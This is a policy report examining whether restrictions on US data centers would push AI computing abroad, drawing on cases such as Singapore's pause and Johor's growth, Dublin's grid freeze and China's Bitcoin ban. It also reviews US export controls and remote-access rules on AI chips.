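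Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to have roughly 2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. At that ratio, adding 0.5 to 1 GW a year would give the Gulf 1 million to 2 million H100-equivalents a year. The United States probably gained 15 million to 35 million in 2026. The Gulf could therefore take in a few large projects that American states turn away, but it could not replace American construction this decade.

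### Theft and foreign law

Brookings also identifies four risks to the United States from putting the most advanced AI computing abroad: theft or sabotage, foreign jurisdiction, dependence on the host country and physical attack. Its paper, partly funded by Google's philanthropic arm, does not estimate how likely each risk is.

Model weights are an obvious target for theft, because a copy gives a rival the finished model without the cost of developing it. An intruder could also secretly alter a model or damage the equipment. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, describe how a technician doing routine maintenance could plant a listening device or replace a part with one that sends data out. They worry most about buildings where several companies rent space, because a Chinese tenant's servers can be centimetres from an American developer's.

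Stargate UAE should be safer than such shared buildings, because its tenants need approval and its American operators can check who goes near the servers. The operators still depend on G42's subsidiary for the buildings, and probably on local contractors for power and cooling.

Keeping the computing in the United States would reduce the risk of theft but not eliminate it. Hackers can attack from anywhere, and employees in California can steal model weights. In 2024, US officials shut down a Chinese-owned data center near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming because they feared surveillance. Shah and Feldman still consider tampering much easier overseas, where American oversight is weaker. The security terms that the US government attaches to export licences can reduce the added risk overseas if they are enforced.

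Guards and contracts offer less protection against the host government's legal power. It can order a company to disclose data or change how it operates, and an American operator must obey local law or leave. In the UAE, Sheikh Tahnoon both controls G42 and advises the president on national security. A developer could encrypt its weights and keep the keys in the United States, but the chips must decrypt the weights to run the model. The risk applies to inference as much as to training, because a company must put its newest model's weights in Abu Dhabi to serve the model from there.

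### Dependence and physical attack

A country that hosts a large share of American AI computing could threaten to interrupt it during a dispute. Brookings compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it doubts that AI computing will become as concentrated as advanced chipmaking. It also warns that the United States might have to commit forces to defend data centers it cannot quickly replace.

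At the growth rates above, the Gulf would hold only a few percent of the computing that American companies use. OpenAI could be more exposed, because it is due to have a gigawatt of capacity in one country. The UAE would also have a lot to lose from a dispute, because it needs American chips, software and spare parts. Its ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, said in May 2026 that the country was "all in on American tech".

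Brookings points out that no agreement with the host can rule out physical attack. American data centers are exposed too, particularly through the power lines and substations outside their fences. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers. But sabotage of this kind is a much smaller threat than Iran's thousands of missiles and drones, which can't easily reach data centers in Texas.

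The disruption from an attack would depend on what the site is used for. Soliman's strongest argument for the Gulf is its location. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to reach South Asia from there and return, compared with 150 to 200 from the US East Coast, which makes the region a good place to run AI for Indian customers. If a site serving those customers went down, they could switch to servers in Europe or Asia, with slower responses, if those had spare capacity. But a company training a model in Abu Dhabi would have to stop until it found another cluster of the same size.

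## Did earlier restrictions move computing abroad, as from Singapore to Malaysia?

Earlier restrictions did move computing abroad, but usually only part of it, and the move was slow where developers first had to build new data centers. After Singapore paused new data centers in 2019, the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor took about five years to reach 400 MW. Ireland's data centers still nearly doubled their electricity use during a four-year freeze on new grid connections around Dublin. Bitcoin mining recovered from a Chinese ban within about seven months because miners could ship their machines abroad.

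### Singapore's pause

By 2019 Singapore was Southeast Asia's main data center hub, and its government thought the industry was growing too fast for an island short of land, water and electricity. Officials approved 14 data centers with 768 MW of IT power in the five years to early 2021, up from 307 MW in the previous five, according to the trade ministry's statement to parliament, *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (MTI, 2021). In 2019 the government told companies that it would release no more State land for data centers and allow no new ones on State land already in use. The state owns most of Singapore's land, so few projects could avoid this pause.

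Singapore's government finished reviewing its policy in January 2022 and said it would be more selective about new data centers. At the time the country had more than 70, with about 1,000 MW of capacity, according to MTI's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022). It has since rationed new capacity through competitions. The first awarded 80 MW in 2023, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The second provisionally awarded 200 MW to four operators in August 2026, out of 20 proposals. Officials will review the need for a third in 18 to 24 months, according to w.media's *Singapore’s DC-CFA2 winners announced; third CFA possible* (2026).

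Singapore's operating capacity hardly grew. It was 1,072 MW in January 2025, according to DC Byte's market study *Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone* (2025). The figure from McKinsey for 2025 is 1.4 GW, probably because McKinsey counts different sites. Less than 2% of data center space was vacant in 2022, and iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand* reports that the shortage raised prices.

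### Johor's growth

Johor lies across a narrow strait from Singapore, so a data center there can serve Singaporean users with almost no extra delay. Johor had almost no data center capacity in 2020, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by the regional economic research office AMRO. DC Byte counted 397 MW in operation by January 2025. The property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield put capacity at 94 MW in 2023 and 1,110 MW in the first half of 2026, according to Yaacob's *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (2026). Johor took about four years from the start of Singapore's pause to reach 100 MW, five to reach 400 MW and seven to pass 1 GW.

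Some accounts make the move look much faster because they count sites that developers had only planned. Fortune (2025) put Johor's capacity at over 1,500 MW in 2024, nearly four times the capacity in operation.

Johor's first large tenants had strong ties to Singapore. Operators built the state's first 200 MW to order, mostly for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Sea, a Singaporean internet company, according to The Edge Singapore. Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba also invested. Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026), a Reuters report, calls Johor the "overwhelming" beneficiary of Singapore's pause and puts the investment at $35 billion. That figure covers money that arrived after the pause, some of which would have come anyway.

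### How much of Johor's growth came from Singapore?

AMRO lists Malaysia's other attractions as cheap electricity, ample water, tax allowances and neutrality between the United States and China. But the Klang Valley, around Kuala Lumpur, is in the same country and had only 107 MW in 37 data centers in 2024, while Johor had 397 MW in 12. The most obvious reason for the difference is that Johor is next to Singapore, though land prices and a welcoming state government may also have helped. Some companies would probably have moved to Johor eventually even without the pause, because Singapore is small and expensive.

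Growing demand for AI explains much of the later growth. In mid-2023, a specialist at the property firm JLL thought Johor could reach about 500 to 700 MW, according to PublicNow (2023). Developers had known about the pause for four years by then, but ChatGPT had been out for only six months. Johor has since passed 1,100 MW, with thousands more planned. Thailand, which doesn't border Singapore, had 859 MW under construction in the first half of 2026, compared with 1,039 MW in Malaysia. Yaacob reports that some of Thailand's growth is overflow from places with stricter rules, but most countries in the region are building data centers.

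Johor's largest AI campus, at 473 MW, would have been very hard to fit into Singapore. The 14 data centers that Singapore approved in the five years to early 2021 averaged 55 MW. According to Epoch AI, workers began clearing the land for the Johor campus in June 2023, the first 50 MW was running by the end of 2024, and 240 MW was running by January 2026. Without Singapore's pause, the owner would probably still have built in Johor or somewhere else with enough room.

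The approval figures give a rough idea of how much capacity the pause displaced. Singapore approved about 150 MW a year in the five years to early 2021. The pause covered the end of that period, so the pace before it may have been as high as 250 MW a year. At those rates, three more years of approvals would have added 460 to 770 MW.

The leakage rate to Johor by the end of 2024 was 26% if only the 200 MW for ByteDance and Sea replaced data centers in Singapore and the pause prevented 770 MW. It was 86% if all of Johor's 397 MW came from Singapore and the pause prevented only 460 MW. Both figures would be higher if some of the prevented data centers would have opened only after 2024, or if the calculation included sites that moved to Batam in Indonesia. Both would be lower if ByteDance and Sea would have chosen Johor even without the pause.

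By the middle of 2026, Johor had at least 340 MW more than the pause could have displaced, even on the highest estimate. Singapore's tight limits since 2022 may explain some of the difference. The credit rating agency Fitch expects much of the demand that Singapore turned away in August 2026 to go to Johor, according to Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026). Still, a JLL manager in Malaysia said in 2026 that Johor had "clearly moved beyond being a spillover market" (NewPages, *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026*, 2026). The pause seems to have given Johor its first operators and grid connections, which made it an obvious choice when AI companies were looking for space.

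### How much more Johor can take

In Johor, Cushman & Wakefield counts 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW planned, with only 0.7% of rental space vacant. JLL counted 1,800 MW under construction in April 2026 (Ong, 2026, *Malaysia’s data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026*). The two construction figures probably differ because Cushman & Wakefield counts a site only once work has begun and the operator has announced an opening date. TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026) gives a pipeline of 8,542 MW, nearly eight times the capacity now running.

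The national plans exceed what Malaysia could soon supply by even more. In November 2026 the investment minister put the combined maximum demand of the country's 117 data centers at about 23,500 MW (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). That is nearly 90% of the 27,000 MW of generating capacity that AMRO gives for Peninsular Malaysia. JLL expected only about 2,100 MW of data centers to be operating nationwide by the end of 2026.

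Many of these reservations may never be used for computing. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators reserve electricity early to lock in the price, because the possible profit can exceed the penalty for not using it. The manager also thought new US chip rules might prevent up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia. AMRO's forecast of 3 to 4 GW in Malaysia by 2029 is a better guide than the total reserved.

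A tariff introduced in July 2025 could also raise data centers' electricity bills by 10 to 14%, AMRO estimates. If electricity is as small a share of an AI data center's total cost in Malaysia as in the United States, the increase would add only about 1% to that cost, which is unlikely to drive many AI companies away. A shortage of power would matter more. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in February 2026 that Malaysia had enough electricity for data centers for two more years, according to w.media's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers*. Malaysia plans to add 6 to 8 GW of gas power by 2030, but it is also closing coal plants.

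Johor's 19 operating data centers have approval to use 21.3 million litres of treated water a day, or 1.05% of the state's output, according to Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026). Their operators had asked for 73.1 million litres, according to EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026). State officials blame drought and El Niño for falling water levels in six dams, and point out that the data centers draw their water from a river instead.

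If Johor completes all 4,198 MW that Cushman & Wakefield counts and water use grows in proportion, data centers will use about 4% of the state's current water output. At AMRO's higher rate of 4.2 million litres a day for every 100 MW, they would use nearly 9%. Operators can reduce this share with closed cooling systems or treated wastewater, which the Chinese operator ZDATA already uses in Johor.

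### Malaysia's own restrictions

Malaysia has begun to restrict data centers too, about five years after Singapore did. In April 2024, Johor set up a committee of 20 agencies to check each project's water and power needs before the developer could apply for planning permission. It rejected around 30% of applications between June and October that year. In late 2025, the state banned two categories of data center that could need as much as 50 million litres of water a day, more than twice what all 19 operating sites are allowed to use in total.

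Malaysia's national government introduced a Data Centre Framework in July 2025, to take effect that October, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). It is also preparing a law on data centers' energy and water use, which should go to the cabinet in 2027, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026). Malaysian states sometimes approve projects without considering whether they have enough water, as the investment minister complained in October 2026 (Alhadjri, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*, 2026).

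So far these rules have done little to keep AI out. Anwar told parliament that Malaysia had stopped approving data centers that came only for cheap water and energy, but that projects bringing advanced technology and AI were "easily approved". The rules may even leave more of the scarce power for AI by keeping ordinary data centers from using it.

Local opposition is growing in Malaysia. In 2026, residents of southern Johor protested against a data center complex, the first such protest in the country. Selangor, Malaysia's richest state, wants 30% local content in new projects. A director at the property firm Savills told Reuters that developers were already asking more about Thailand. If Malaysia tightens its rules further, some projects may move again.

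### Dublin's freeze on grid connections

In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator told grid operators to offer a data center a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The regulator said a moratorium was not appropriate, but the law firm William Fry considers its rules to have amounted to one. Data Center Frontier's *Data Center Firms Feel the Business Impact of Dublin Power Constraints* reports that EirGrid, which runs the national grid, halted talks on about 30 proposed projects.

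Irish data centers nevertheless kept growing, as figures from the national statistics office, the CSO, show:

| Year | Electricity used by data centers (GWh) | Increase on the previous year (GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4,012 | 982 |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 1,261 |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 1,066 |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 634 |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 690 |

The freeze blocked new connections but left companies free to use those they already had. A data center often takes several years to fill with servers, so consumption can rise long after the last contract is signed. EirGrid expects demand under existing contracts to grow from 9.4 TWh in 2025 to 14.6 TWh in 2034, according to the regulator, the CRU. Actual use in 2025 was 7.7 TWh, so that forecast may be too high, but Irish data centers still have room to grow under old contracts.

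Growth in consumption slowed after about two years. If consumption had kept rising by 1,100 GWh a year, the average for 2021 to 2023, it would have been about 880 GWh higher in 2025, equivalent to 100 MW running continuously. The freeze probably prevented more growth than this, because AI would have increased demand in 2024 and 2025. But the freeze had little effect in its first few years.

Some of the projects blocked in Dublin went to other European cities. Amazon decided to build in London instead, and Microsoft considered London, Frankfurt and Madrid, according to eMarketer's *Ireland’s EirGrid dashes tech giants’ cloud dreams with data center moratorium*. ABC News' *Ireland embraced data centers that the AI boom needs* reports that other developers looked to the Irish Midlands. Nobody seems to have totaled the capacity each place gained, so a leakage rate for Dublin would be a guess.

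Amazon's customers could move their computing abroad much faster than Amazon could relocate its data centers. According to the trade publication DCD, one AWS customer said that Dublin had no power left for additional AI chips and that AWS would direct users to spare capacity in Sweden and elsewhere in the EU. Cloud Computing News (2026) reports that Amazon also has an internal plan to move some of its own retail systems out of the Dublin region because of the risk of power shortages.

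Ireland reopened grid connections to new data centers in December 2025. They must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their maximum demand. Within six years, they must also meet at least 80% of their annual demand from new Irish renewable projects. Providing the generation or storage will raise costs, but a developer willing to pay can build near Dublin again.

### Amsterdam's restrictions

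Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centers in July 2019. They allowed them again about a year later, but only in certain areas and with limits on power. In February 2022 the national government blocked new hyperscale data centers, which it defined as sites covering more than 10 hectares and drawing at least 70 MW. It made exceptions for parts of two northern municipalities, Het Hogeland and Hollands Kroon, where Google and Microsoft already had large campuses.

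These rules pushed large projects towards the northern Netherlands as well as abroad. The year-long local pause did not stop national growth. According to Statistics Netherlands, Dutch data centers more than doubled their electricity use between 2017 and 2021, to about 3.7 TWh. As in Ireland, much of that growth came from sites companies had started before the restrictions.

The best-known cancelled project was a very large campus that Meta planned in Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam, and gave up in 2022 after strong political opposition. Meta announced a campus in Talavera de la Reina, Spain, the same year, but the Dutch project did not necessarily move there. Meta was building in several countries at once and might have wanted both.

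### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China's 2021 crackdown on Bitcoin mining is the clearest case of computing leaving a country quickly. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that guess numbers in a lottery for new coins, and the total number of guesses per second shows how much mining is happening worldwide. China's central government called for the crackdown in May, several provinces closed mines over the next few weeks, and a formal nationwide ban followed in September.

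The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, estimates each country's share of the world's Bitcoin mining from the internet addresses of miners in mining pools. China's share was about 46% in April 2021. Total mining worldwide fell by 38% in June as Chinese miners switched off, but had returned to about its May level by the end of the year.

| Share of the world's Bitcoin mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
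|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |

The jump in the American share by August overstates the early relocation. If China's 46% had disappeared and no other country had added machines, the American share would have risen from 17% to 31%. Most of the increase to 35% therefore came from a smaller world total. By January 2022 the total had recovered, so the United States actually had more than twice as much mining as before the ban.

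China's share was probably never zero. It reappeared at about 22% in September 2021, and the Cambridge researchers suspected that many miners had kept mining in secret, using foreign internet addresses to hide their locations. The ban may have only halved Chinese mining.

The leakage rate was close to 100% by early 2022, assuming that global mining would have stayed at its May 2021 level without the ban. Mining would probably have grown, though, since the price of Bitcoin reached a record in November 2021, so the rate was probably lower. Some of the new machines in the United States were also on order before the ban.

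Bitcoin's design encourages mining to recover after a shutdown. In 2021 it paid miners a total of about 900 new coins a day, however many machines were running. When Chinese miners switched off, the remaining miners earned more per machine, which gave them a reason to add machines. A shortage of AI computing also raises the price that owners can charge, but no rule keeps their total revenue constant.

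### Why AI clusters are harder to move

A Bitcoin mining machine can work almost anywhere with cheap electricity. It typically draws about 3 kW, needs only a slow internet connection and works independently of the machines beside it, so some machines can stop for an hour without causing problems. An operator can put hundreds of them in a shipping container with fans, switch them off when power is expensive and sell them second-hand.

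An AI server with 72 of Nvidia's latest chips draws more than 40 times as much power and usually needs liquid cooling. For training, it must also stay closely linked to many others, so the receiving site needs a specialised building. The chips may also need a US export licence. An owner who took an AI cluster apart and shipped it would lose months of valuable computing.

The location of AI computing can change quickly even if AI companies don't move old clusters. At recent growth rates, most of the chips running a year from now will be new, and their owners can send them wherever a building is ready. How quickly computing relocates then depends mainly on how long it takes to prepare a site with power. In Johor, the first 50 MW of the largest AI campus took about a year and a half. A company that can rent space in a finished building could be ready in a few months.

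### What carbon leakage suggests

Economists have spent much longer studying whether climate rules drive factories abroad. *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) combined 310 estimates from 25 studies of leakage, the rise in emissions abroad as a share of the emissions cut at home. Without border charges, which make importers pay for the carbon emitted in producing their goods, leakage was usually between 5 and 25%, with an average of 14%. With them, it was usually between −5 and 15%, with an average of 6%. A negative figure means that emissions abroad fell too. Border charges reduced leakage by about 6 percentage points after allowing for other differences between the studies.

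These estimates come from economic models, which simulate what companies would do. Studies of what happened under the EU's carbon market have generally found little or no leakage, partly because carbon prices were low for years and the EU gave heavy industry many free permits.

Leakage of AI computing could be much higher than 14%. A steelmaker can pay a carbon price and keep using a plant that will last for decades, but a moratorium blocks a new data center before the developer has spent most of the money. New charges and lost tax breaks are more like a carbon price, and they probably cause much less relocation.

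The world market for chips could raise leakage further. When a group of countries uses less oil, the price falls and other countries burn more, which accounts for much of the leakage in many climate models. Likewise, if American companies can't install all the chips they have ordered, buyers elsewhere may get them sooner or more cheaply. Nearly all the blocked computing could reappear elsewhere if chip production is what limits AI computing worldwide, but other countries can absorb less of it if electricity is scarce everywhere.

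In carbon models, leakage also falls when more countries join the same policy, because companies have fewer places to go. The same should be true of data centers. If one American state banned them, companies could still build in the 49 others, and under a national ban they could still build in the Gulf, Malaysia or Canada.

Border charges are harder to copy. A customs officer can tax a shipment of steel, but the answers an AI model sends from Abu Dhabi to New York cross the border as ordinary data. A government would find it easier to tax the company that owns the data center, as President Trump has threatened to do, or to control chip exports. Neither would work quite like the border charges in Branger and Quirion's studies, so their 6-point figure is a poor guide to how much either measure would reduce leakage.

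### When computing moves quickly, slowly or not at all

Computing moved fastest when the equipment already existed and another place had room for it. AWS could send customers from Dublin to spare servers in Sweden, and Bitcoin miners needed only months to restart in Texas or Kazakhstan. A host could still run out of capacity, as Kazakhstan did when it ran short of electricity the winter after the Chinese ban. It cut off many miners, and its share of world mining fell.

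Computing moved slowly when the host had to start from almost nothing. Johor needed land, grid connections and experienced operators before it could take much of Singapore's demand. Now that it has them, it is expanding much faster, adding more than 200 MW in the first half of 2026. The UAE and other hosts that already have large sites under construction should also respond faster to a new restriction than Johor did in 2019.

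Much of the computing stayed in place when companies could keep using their existing capacity. Irish data centers grew for four years on old grid contracts, and neither Singapore nor the Netherlands forced existing sites to close. The Dutch exceptions for the north and the search for sites in the Irish Midlands also kept some projects in those countries.

Some customers chose to pay more instead of moving. More than 95% of Singapore's data center space was occupied in the first half of 2026, even though nearby Johor was cheaper. Banks and other companies that need quick connections to each other have good reasons to stay. A developer training an AI model has less reason to stay, but with only 0.7% of Johor's rental space vacant, it would probably have to wait for a new building there too.

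## What control does the United States keep over computing built abroad?

The United States can decide where most of the world's advanced AI chips go, because American companies design them and factories use American technology to make them. It has used this power mainly to keep chips from Chinese companies. Under the rules in force in late 2026, an American company can take its chips to Finland or Malaysia without an export licence, and approved companies can take them to the UAE. Export controls therefore do little to stop AI computing from leaving the country, but the government could change the rules within days.

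### How a chip reaches a foreign data center

An Nvidia chip bound for Abu Dhabi or Johor may never enter the United States. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and another company builds it into a server, often elsewhere in Asia. American export law still applies because of the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology, software or machinery.

The seller first checks how powerful the chip is. The usual measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do nearly 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is nearly 16,000. The strictest controls cover data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some less powerful ones. Any Nvidia chip that a company would choose for a large new AI data center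 is well above 4,800.

The seller then checks where the chip is going, who will receive it, where that company's parent has its headquarters and what the buyer will do with it. If the shipment needs an export licence, the exporter (usually the chipmaker or the company selling the finished servers) applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can also review the application. Commerce then approves it, refuses it or attaches conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips.

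US export controls still apply after the chips are delivered. An owner may need a new licence to send them to another country or transfer them to another company in the same one. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, and civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. The Commerce Department can also bar a company from receiving American technology, which could be worse than a fine for the owner of a large AI data center because it would get no more chips.

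### From a worldwide cap to separate deals

The US government began restricting AI chip exports to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules several times. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration extended them worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the rule's two main parts: a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and new controls on unpublished AI model weights.

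The rule exempted 18 allies, including Canada, Finland, Germany and Ireland, and capped what most other countries could buy. The basic cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, a fifth of the computing capacity planned for the first phase of Stargate UAE. Small orders needed no licence, up to a limit that Export Compliance Daily puts at 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s.

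The Diffusion Rule would also have limited relocation directly. The largest American cloud companies could have obtained a general authorisation to build abroad only if they kept at least half of their AI computing in the United States and put no more than 7% of it in any one country outside the group of allies.

None of this took effect in practice. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It repealed most of the rule only in November 2026. The repeal also removed the special controls on model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

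Since May 2025 the administration has negotiated with countries one at a time. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, supported deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia but argued for keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies. It warned that undemocratic countries with capital, energy and flexible regulation could otherwise overtake the United States in computing. The deals have no equivalent of the 50% and 7% limits that would have addressed this risk, so whether it happens now depends mostly on how fast the Gulf can build.

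### The rules in force

The current rules come largely from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. Together with a July rule on the UAE, they produce very different treatment for different hosts:

| Where the chips go | For an American company | For a local company |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, Germany or Japan | No licence | No licence |
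| UAE | No licence if approved | No licence if approved, as G42 is |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | No licence, but the exporter must report the shipment | Licence |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence | Licence |
| China | Licence | Licence |

A shipment to any country also needs a licence if the seller knows that the data center will supply a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies.

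According to the table, an American company that cannot get power or a permit at home faces few obstacles to building abroad. It needs no licence in Canada or Finland, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranked just behind the UAE if American projects ran a year late. Saudi Arabia is the only main host where it still needs a licence for its own data center.

The rules could still change quickly. Commerce issued the November rule without asking for comments, and the rule took effect three days after its release. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, and Commerce may then revise the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, though Commerce normally handles export controls.

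### The UAE's terms

In May 2025 the US government agreed to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 20% of them for G42. An earlier proposal had set the limit at 100,000. Later rounds of licences were to depend on the matching investment the UAE had promised to make in the United States, according to *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* (Tom's Hardware).

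The limit of 500,000 chips a year was too high to hold the UAE back. TrendForce's estimate of the power used by Nvidia's GB300 servers implies that 500,000 chips need about 970 MW, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia together will probably complete no more than 1 GW of data center capacity a year before 2030. G42's share of 100,000 chips would alone fill the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi. If each chip is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, one year's allowance would be 25 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the UAE over three years.

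The Commerce Department was more cautious when it issued the first licences under the deal, in October 2025. They covered only data centers run by American companies, and G42 received none. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that only approved American operators could run the chips. Some officials and legislators still thought the agreement lacked precise safeguards, given the UAE's long economic ties with China.

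A month later, on November 19, 2025, Commerce began to license Gulf companies themselves, authorising G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips, enough for about 70 MW. In a memo for the Middle East Institute, Soliman called the sale modest but saw it as the legal mechanism for a much larger build-up.

Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department did not publish. Soliman urged the department to publish requirements covering guards and physical access, cybersecurity, and the leakage of technology to restricted countries. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether G42 has to report who rents its chips, or how often American inspectors can visit.

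The number of chips that reached the Gulf in 2026 is not public either. It was probably small, because the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi were still being commissioned in December and Humain's October order was only due to start arriving by the end of the year.

### Why the UAE hardly needs licences now

The United States loosened its export controls on the UAE on July 10, 2026. The Commerce Department removed the UAE from the groups of countries that raise concerns about chemical, biological and missile technology, and put it in a tier with Japan and South Korea (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*). The UAE government and approved companies can now get AI chips without a licence. The approved companies include G42, its cloud business Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military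 equipment*, Reuters). The department cited the UAE's help during the war with Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States.

This gave up much of the American leverage in the 2025 deal. Commerce could enforce the annual limit, G42's 20% share and the matching investment by withholding licences, but that doesn't work on companies that no longer need them. The UAE may still keep to the limit because it promised to, and Commerce could presumably withdraw approval from a company that broke the terms. Withdrawing approval would be a much more drastic step than delaying a licence application for a few months.

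Under the July rule, approved American developers no longer risk a long wait for an export licence, which was one of the main risks of building in Abu Dhabi. That risk remains in Saudi Arabia, where Humain and its American partners must apply for a licence for each large purchase.

### Malaysia and chip smuggling

Since July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry has required a permit to export powerful American AI chips from the country or ship them through it. Companies must also notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they suspect that goods not on the official control list will be misused. The government introduced the rule under American pressure to stop chips from reaching China.

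The Malaysian permit covers only chips that leave the country, so it doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Johor. It also depends on officials finding smugglers' shipments. The gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025 suggests that Malaysian officials had been missing a lot of them, although most of that period came before the permit rule.

The US government's November 2026 rule named Malaysia as one of five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that buyers there may pass chips on to forbidden users. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) links the concern to Megaspeed, a Chinese company that reportedly arranged deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026)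 reports that House Democrats have asked for records of a related investigation in Singapore to see whether American officials mishandled it.

The rule also exposes host governments to penalties. If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, require more licences for chips or lower its status in the export control system. Malaysia sells a lot of electronics to the United States, so import restrictions could cost it far more than its data centers earn.

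Malaysian and Chinese data center owners in Johor will have to apply for licences, while Amazon and Microsoft will not. This could shift much of Johor's growth to American companies. If the new rules stop as much planned capacity in Southeast Asia as Mustaffa's source expected, they will also free up land and grid connections. An American developer could then find room for its chips in Johor sooner than the tiny vacancy rate suggests.

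### Chinese companies that rent abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country. The Commerce Department had decided in January 2009 that providing computing through the cloud was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stayed in the host country and only data crossed the border. This was one reason Chinese companies such as ByteDance used data centers in Johor, Malaysia.

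The new rule ends most of this freedom. A shipment of chips needs a licence if the seller knows that a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. That limit equals the computing power of about 760 H100s, too little for any serious effort to train a leading model. Stargate UAE's new chips could provide that much while drawing well under 1 MW.

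US controls still apply to chips after they arrive abroad. If an owner in Johor stops renting its chips to a Singaporean bank and rents them to a Chinese AI developer instead, the change can require a licence, even if the owner took no part in the original sale. Morrison Foerster notes that Commerce adds up capacity across data centers that share work as one system, so an owner can't avoid the capacity limit by dividing a cluster between two linked buildings. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to new chips.

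The rule does not ban Chinese tenants. Commerce will consider applications case by case, so the effect depends on how many it approves. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. ByteDance could therefore keep using chips in Johor to pick videos for TikTok. But the same chips can also train a language model, and a data center owner may find it hard to tell which job a customer is running.

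Owners must investigate their customers, including for indirect Chinese ownership, but a Chinese company could conceal its involvement through a shell company in a third country. It could also rent 700 H100s in each of 20 unlinked data centers, for a total of 14,000. These would be too scattered to train one large model efficiently but could still be used for inference.

Chinese companies that lose computing in Malaysia may be able to replace some of it in China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China chips like Nvidia's H200, as long as the sales meet certain conditions. One condition is that the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, which excludes Nvidia's newest models. A Chinese developer that lost its rented GB300s in Johor could therefore still buy weaker Nvidia chips for a data center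 at home.

### Control through American operators

The US government can also regulate American companies that run data centers abroad, because international law lets a country claim authority over its own companies when they act in other countries. It already uses this principle to order American cloud companies to hand over data they store overseas. It could also require data center operators to report very large training runs, check that AI developers keep their commitments, or stop serving a customer.

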